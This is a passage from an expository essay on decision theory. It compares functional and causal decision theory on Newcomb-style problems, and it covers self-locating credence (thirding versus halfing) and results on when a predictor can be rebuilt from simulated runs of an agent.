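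Human beings are much harder to write proofs about than a one-line program, so Neal may still be right that nobody could predict all of us with near-perfect accuracy without simulating us. But his claim depends on how complicated the participants are, not just on how accurate the predictions are.

### Choosing an act or choosing what to be like

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses what its decision function returns wherever that function runs. When the agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines a world in which the predictor's model of it also takes both, so the opaque box is empty. When it considers smoking in the smoking lesion problem, it imagines no change in the lesion, because the lesion doesn't run the agent's decision function.

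Neal doubts that FDT is needed. If the predictor's model is a conscious simulation, CDT already recommends one box. If the predictor uses statistics, he thinks FDT either takes both boxes, doing no better than CDT, or has to imagine that everyone who supplied the data chose differently, which he calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". He finds it hard to say whether a model could be too accurate to count as statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious. A predictor that proves what a program will return seems to be such a case.

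Schwarz, among others, objects that FDT replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should I be like?". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says its supporters judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By this standard, the victim in his blackmail case should expose the blackmailer despite the consequences. But someone making this decision already faces a blackmailer. Being someone whom blackmailers avoid would have been useful, but it is no longer an option.

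FDT's reply is that the agent is choosing an act, rather than first adopting a character and then acting in keeping with it. The agent works out which output of its decision function would have the best results for its current input, and that output is its act. If agent() doesn't randomise and returns 1 when the predictor runs it, it can't return 2 for the same input when the actual choice is made. This agent therefore can't follow advice to be disposed to take one box but then take both.

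Neal attributes a related view to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. On that view, you made your decision before the prediction, because deliberation only reveals an opinion you already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different conclusion. FDT doesn't need the claim about timing. It allows the agent to change its mind during deliberation, as long as the predictor's model goes through the same change.

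The reply works less well when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and an FDT agent sees the million. The agent could take both boxes and get $1,001,000, since the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents that take one box on seeing the million find it there far more often than agents that take both. A critic can accept this and still ask why it should guide an agent that already sees the money. The same disagreement arises over whether to pay Omega after seeing heads.

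If the predictor runs agent("full"), a causal theorist has another reason to leave the $1,000. Suppose the simulation is perfect and you intend to take both boxes. The predictor will leave the real box empty, so if you see the million, you must be the simulation, and you should take one box to make the predictor fill the real one. If you intend to take one box, you may be either the real participant or the simulation. If these are equally likely, your expected gain from taking one box rather than both is $499,500. A CDT agent that cares about the real participant's winnings can therefore settle on one box, but not on two, while considering only what its own act will cause.

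## Can every kind of prediction be rebuilt from runs of the agent?

The causal argument for one-boxing, that the agent might be a simulation, requires a predictor that runs the agent. A personality test or a twin's own reasoning can also track the agent's policy, and neither obviously contains a call to agent(). Cooper and colleagues ask whether any such connection between policy and prediction can be replaced with simulated runs that have the same effect. If so, a CDT agent that doesn't know which run it is in might choose the best policy in all these problems.

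A *dependence function* F describes each link by giving the behaviour of a predictor or twin for each policy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes one box with probability p, F(p) is the probability that the predictor expects one box. A predictor that runs the agent once and uses the answer has F(p) = p. A predictor that is right 75% of the time has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The function covers anything the agent would infer about the predictor from its own policy, whether or not the policy causes it, so the ex ante value in these results is the evidential one.

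### Thirding and halfing

A predictor can be 75% accurate by running the agent half the time and guessing otherwise. If a coin flip determines whether it guesses, the program calls the agent once on heads, for the real choice, and twice on tails, for the simulation and the real choice. When the agent chooses, it therefore needs a probability that it is in the simulation.

This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which someone is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. The puzzle is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. *Halfing* keeps the probability of heads at ½, since she was certain to wake either way, and splits the other ½ equally between the two tails wakings. *Thirding* gives each of the three possible wakings ⅓, since all three happen equally often over many repetitions. Against the 75%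 predictor, the agent's credence that it is the simulation is ¼ under halfing and ⅓ under thirding.

Both rules lead a CDT agent to take one box for a million dollars, but they can disagree when the prize is smaller:

| | Credence in being the simulation | Gain from one-boxing, $1,000,000 prize | Gain from one-boxing, $2,500 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | ⅓ | $332,667 | $167 |
| Halfing | ¼ | $249,250 | −$125 |

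With the $2,500 prize, a policy of one-boxing is worth $1,875 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $1,625, so thirding, unlike halfing, leads to the better policy.

Halfing also makes the advice depend on how the programmer produces the errors. The predictor that always runs the agent and sometimes flips the answer has the same F, but every run of the program calls the agent twice, so both rules give a credence of ½. For the $2,500 prize, one-boxing gains $125 under either rule. A CDT agent that uses halfing would take one box against this predictor and two against the one that tosses a coin.

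### Why the best policy passes the test

Thirding sets the credence in each call equal to the expected number of times the program reaches it, divided by the expected total number of calls. Piccione and Rubinstein proposed this rule in 1997 under the name "consistent beliefs". If the absent-minded driver plans to continue with probability ⅔, the rule gives a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first intersection.

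Under CDT, the agent then tests each policy by supposing that it follows the policy at every other call and asking whether some other action would be better at this one. If none would, the policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) credit Piccione and Rubinstein with this way of resolving the driver's paradox, and note that in many games where players forget, it is hard to make sense of a player controlling future actions.

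The driver's case shows why thirding and this test fit together. If he continues with probability p, he reaches 1 + p intersections on average, so his credence in the first is 1/(1 + p) and in the second p/(1 + p). Continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses 3 at the second. His expected gain from continuing now is

(4 − 3p − 3p) / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of his ex ante payoff 4p − 3p², and the denominator is the expected number of calls. At his best plan, p = ⅔, the slope is zero, so he has no reason to change his mind.

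The same relation holds whenever every call runs the agent itself. If the agent shifts its policy very slightly towards some action, the chance that this changes the results of two calls in one run is negligible compared with the chance that it changes one. The effect on the ex ante value is therefore the sum of the effects of changing each call alone, each weighted by how often the program reaches that call. Thirding weights the calls in the same proportions. At the best policy, no small shift can raise the ex ante value, so no action looks better to the agent during a call. This is Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem that CDT with thirding always accepts an ex ante optimal policy.

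### Which predictions can sampled runs reproduce?

To use the theorem elsewhere, we have to replace the predictor with runs of the agent. The predictor can call the agent N times, with a fresh random draw each time, and choose its prediction from the N answers by any rule, including a randomized one. Cooper and colleagues prove that this procedure can reproduce F if and only if F is a polynomial that we can write with non-negative coefficients.

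The polynomial may use p and 1 − p as separate quantities, so F can qualify even if one way of writing it contains a minus sign. The condition applies to the probability of each possible prediction, so both F(p) and 1 − F(p) must meet it. The 75% predictor meets the condition, because F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) and 1 − F(p) = 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p).

The condition is necessary because the probability of any sequence of answers is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, and the predictor's rule only multiplies each product by a number between 0 and 1 and adds the results. It is sufficient because we can multiply any term with fewer than N factors by p + (1 − p), which equals 1, until every term has exactly N factors, one for each answer. The coefficients then determine how often to make each prediction for each possible count of one-box answers.

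Even some simple functions can't be rebuilt from runs of the agent. Take F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which describes a predictor that never expects one-boxing from an agent with a fixed choice but always expects it from an agent that tosses a fair coin. If the agent always takes both boxes, all N answers are "two", and the predictor must expect two-boxing after seeing them because F(0) = 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin also gives N answers of "two" with probability (½)^N, so the predictor would expect two-boxing from it at least that often. But F(½) = 1 means that the predictor never expects two-boxing from this agent.

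For a choice between two actions, Cooper and colleagues find that a polynomial F can be rebuilt from runs of the agent exactly when it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, or is always 0 or always 1. The conditions are more complicated with three or more actions.

### A twin who is woken twice

Their main example is a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea chooses once. Her twin, Theodora, takes a drug that stops her forming memories, then wakes twice and chooses each time. If Theodora defects at either waking, she counts as having defected. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff, which is the same as in the ordinary twin dilemma.

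Theodora reasons much like Dorothea but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is ½ when p is ½, but it only ranges from 1/6 to 5/6, so Theodora still wavers when Dorothea doesn't. Although the last coefficient is negative, F passes the test, and three runs are enough to reproduce it:

```python
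def theodora():
    votes = [agent(), agent(), agent()]
    majority = "C" if votes.count("C") >= 2 else "D"
    if random() < 5/6:
        return majority
    return "D" if majority == "C" else "C"
```

def world():
    first = theodora()
    second = theodora()
    twin = "C" if first == second == "C" else "D"
    mine = agent()
    return payoff[mine, twin]
```

The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³. Theodora follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6, so she cooperates with probability F(p) = 1/6 + ⅔(3p² − 2p³).

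Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation at both wakings is worth 3 to her. The ex ante value of her policy is therefore

2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

where the square is there because Theodora has to cooperate twice.

From the inside, the program has seven calls, and six of them are Theodora's simulations. Thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 that she is making her own choice and 6/7 that she is helping to determine one of Theodora's. In a simulation, her answer matters only if the other two votes split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6, and this helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking. Her expected gain from cooperating is

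6/7 × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

This is one seventh of the slope of the ex ante value, as we expect from the theorem. It is zero near p = 0.36 and p = 0.88.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value | Gain from cooperating at this call | Does CDT with thirding accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −2/7 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −2/7 | no |

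### Accepting a policy and recommending it

CDT accepts the best policy in this table, but it also accepts the worst policy available to Dorothea, p = 0.36, because cooperating and defecting look equally good to her at that probability. This policy is fragile, though, because if she expected to cooperate slightly more often, cooperating would look better and she would move towards p = 0.88.

Pure defection is a harder case because it is stable under small changes. If Dorothea expects to defect at every call, then in any simulation the other two votes are for defection, and her own vote can't change the majority. Even if she is almost certain that she is one of Theodora's simulations, she may see nothing to gain by cooperating.

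Such a trap can cost an agent much more. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem with three simulations and a majority vote, thirding allows the best policy, which is worth slightly more than $1,000,000, but it also allows always taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000. An agent that expects its other three runs to take both boxes can't fill the opaque box by itself, so it may as well collect the $1,000.

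This problem doesn't arise with only one simulation. The ex ante value in the ordinary Newcomb problem is then a straight line in p with positive slope, so one-boxing is the only policy that CDT with thirding accepts. The problem can arise only when it is worth changing the outputs of several calls together but not the output of any one call alone.

Every ex ante optimal policy is on the accepted list. An agent told to choose the accepted policy with the highest ex ante value would therefore make the same choice as an agent that ranks all policies by ex ante value, and the second agent wouldn't need to work out where it might be. The theorem offers a causal theorist a defence of the best policy once the agent expects to follow it. Cooper and colleagues present their project this way, as a search for beliefs that justify good policies.

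### Approximating a smooth link

In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both wakings with that same overall probability, so at each waking

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

A square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of runs can reproduce this F exactly, but they can come close. Theodora runs the agent N times and applies F to the share of runs in which it cooperated. If four runs return C, D, C and C, the share is 0.75, and she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. When p is ½, the true value of F is 0.707, and her average probability of cooperating is 0.632 with one run and 0.690 with four.

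Cooper and colleagues show that this works for every continuous F (one without jumps). As N grows, the largest error over all policies shrinks to zero, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the real one. CDT with thirding accepts the best policy in each approximate problem, so there is always a sequence of accepted policies that approaches a best policy of the real problem.

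Dorothea's ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always cooperate. With N runs at each waking, thirding gives her a credence of 1/(2N + 1) in making her own choice, and each simulated vote has a tiny effect. Her gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1), which is small but positive. When N is large enough, cooperation is the only policy she can accept.

Cooper and colleagues show that, for some odd sequence of approximations, any policy can be the limit of accepted ones. Suppose the agent's payoff is F(p). We can add ripples to the approximations of F, small enough that the approximations still converge to F. The slope is zero at the top and bottom of every ripple, and CDT with thirding accepts each of these points. The case for the optimal policies is stronger, because every sequence of approximations has accepted policies that approach them.

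### Models that are right only nearby

The test of a policy depends only on what happens after small changes to it, so a model needn't be accurate for policies far from the one the agent expects to follow. This suggests a local method. The agent starts from a policy, builds a set of simulated runs that matches F and its slope there, and applies thirding to them. It would use a different set of runs for a different policy. The method works if and only if F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope at every policy.

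If the drugged Dorothea expects always to cooperate, one run per waking is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the run returns C and 0.527 if it returns D. Her overall probability of cooperating is then 0.907 at p = 0.9, very close to the true 0.906, but 0.527 at p = 0, where the true value is 0.316. Dorothea has a credence of ⅓ that she is making her own choice, where cooperating loses 1.6 because of the drug, and ⅔ that she is in a simulation, where it gains 1.2. Cooperating therefore gains 0.27 on average, so she has no reason to stop.

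The method accepts the same policies as the exact one where both apply. However, it requires the agent to hold the odd belief that the simulations other people run vary with its policy but aren't caused by it.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a theory that drops the simulations and assigns the credences directly. They call it Generalised Generalised Thirding. It gives the predictor or twin a weight that reflects how strongly F responds to the agent's policy, and then applies thirding as if that weight were a number of runs. In the drugged twin's case, they use a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea's own choice and 2 for each of Theodora's wakings. The three methods then give different credences for the same situation:

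| Method | Total weight | Credence in making her own choice | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs per waking | 2,001 | 1/2,001 | about 0.0004 |
| One local run per waking | 3 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding | 4.8 | 1/6 | 0.17 |

In each row, the gain multiplied by the total weight is about 0.8, the slope of the ex ante value, so the methods give the same answer on whether to cooperate. But if we chose other weights, Dorothea's credence that she is making her own choice would change again, though her evidence would not. This is hard to accept if the credence is supposed to describe where she is, and easier if it is only a way of calculating the slope.

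Her credence in being part of Theodora is also strange because Theodora may see different things than she does. An agent could refuse to consider any situation that doesn't match its own observations. But Cooper and colleagues point out that giving twins differently coloured shoes would then be enough to stop CDT from accepting the ex ante optimal policy.

### Predictors that punish randomising

Nozick's original predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomizes its choice. Its dependence function is 1 if p is exactly 1 and 0 for every smaller p, so it is discontinuous at p = 1. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, while one that takes one box with probability 0.999999 always finds the opaque box empty.

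No number of runs can copy a predictor that fills the box only if the agent is certain to take one box. One could run the agent N times and fill the box only if every run takes one box, which has probability p^N if the agent takes one box with probability p. With 1,000 runs, an agent with p = 0.9993 still finds the million about half the time. More runs catch this agent but miss others that randomise even less. Any other rule based on a fixed number of runs also fills the box with a probability that is a polynomial in p. The predictor's own probability jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1, and polynomials can't get uniformly close to a function with a jump.

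This doesn't yet show that CDT must reject one-boxing here. An agent might still think that its answer could be the prediction, and that returning 1 would fill the box. If it gave this a credence above 1/1001, it would have a causal reason to take one box. Cooper and colleagues use a different story to show that sometimes no such belief can help.

A predictor gives the agent a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if the agent's policy was to drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The only optimal policy is never to drink. Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If its answer is the prediction, the answer makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is good, and drinking gains 1. Any nonzero credence in being the real agent therefore makes drinking look better,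 so CDT rejects the optimal policy.

The theorem covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, an agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of itself that is sure to exist or might exist, and must expect its action in that case to affect what the copy does. Second, it must give no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. Without the second condition, the agent could worry about poisoned wine that it knows isn't there.

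### Sampling actions and reading probabilities

A predictor that punishes randomising has to know the agent's probabilities exactly, and it can't learn them by watching a finite number of choices. It can learn them from the source code:

```python
    prediction = agent()
    p = probability_of(1, source_code(agent))
```

The first line runs the agent and gets one action. The second gets the whole policy as a number without needing the random draw, perhaps by following the agent's reasoning up to the draw and calculating the chance of each result.

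A predictor that reads p and one that runs the agent can have the same dependence function. For example, a predictor that reads p and then fills the box with probability p behaves just like one that runs the agent once, so the agent can treat it as a simulation. But only a predictor that reads p can respond with certainty to the difference between p = 0.999999 and p = 1.

Cooper and colleagues found that an agent can rule out the best policy if it supposes that it supplies a whole policy, to which the predictor then applies F, though this may seem more natural when the predictor reads probabilities. In their example, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. If the predictor expects it to take a particular box, it puts $3 in the other one. If it expects the agent to take neither, it puts $3 in a box at random, and if it expects the agent to randomise, it leaves both empty. The predictor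 predicts each action with a probability equal to the fourth power of the agent's own probability for it, as though four runs had to agree.

The best policy is to take neither box about 95% of the time, and otherwise to take one box about 79% of the time and the other about 21%. Suppose the agent favours box 1. If it is the real agent, box 2 is more likely to hold the money, so it wants to take box 2. If it supplies the policy that the predictor reads, it wants the $3 to go into box 1, so it would supply a policy of taking box 2 for certain. Either way it would abandon the best policy, but it has no reason to do so if it thinks of the predictor as four separate runs and of itself as one of them.

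Those runs must also make independent random draws. In a simpler version of the offer, the predictor runs the agent once and puts the $3 in whichever box that run doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the draws are independent, the agent should choose a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If the predictor's run and the real agent share a draw, any box the real agent takes is empty and it loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither also expects the $3 to be in a random box, so it expects an average profit of 50 cents from taking one. CDT therefore rejects the best policy, even though the prediction comes only from running the agent.
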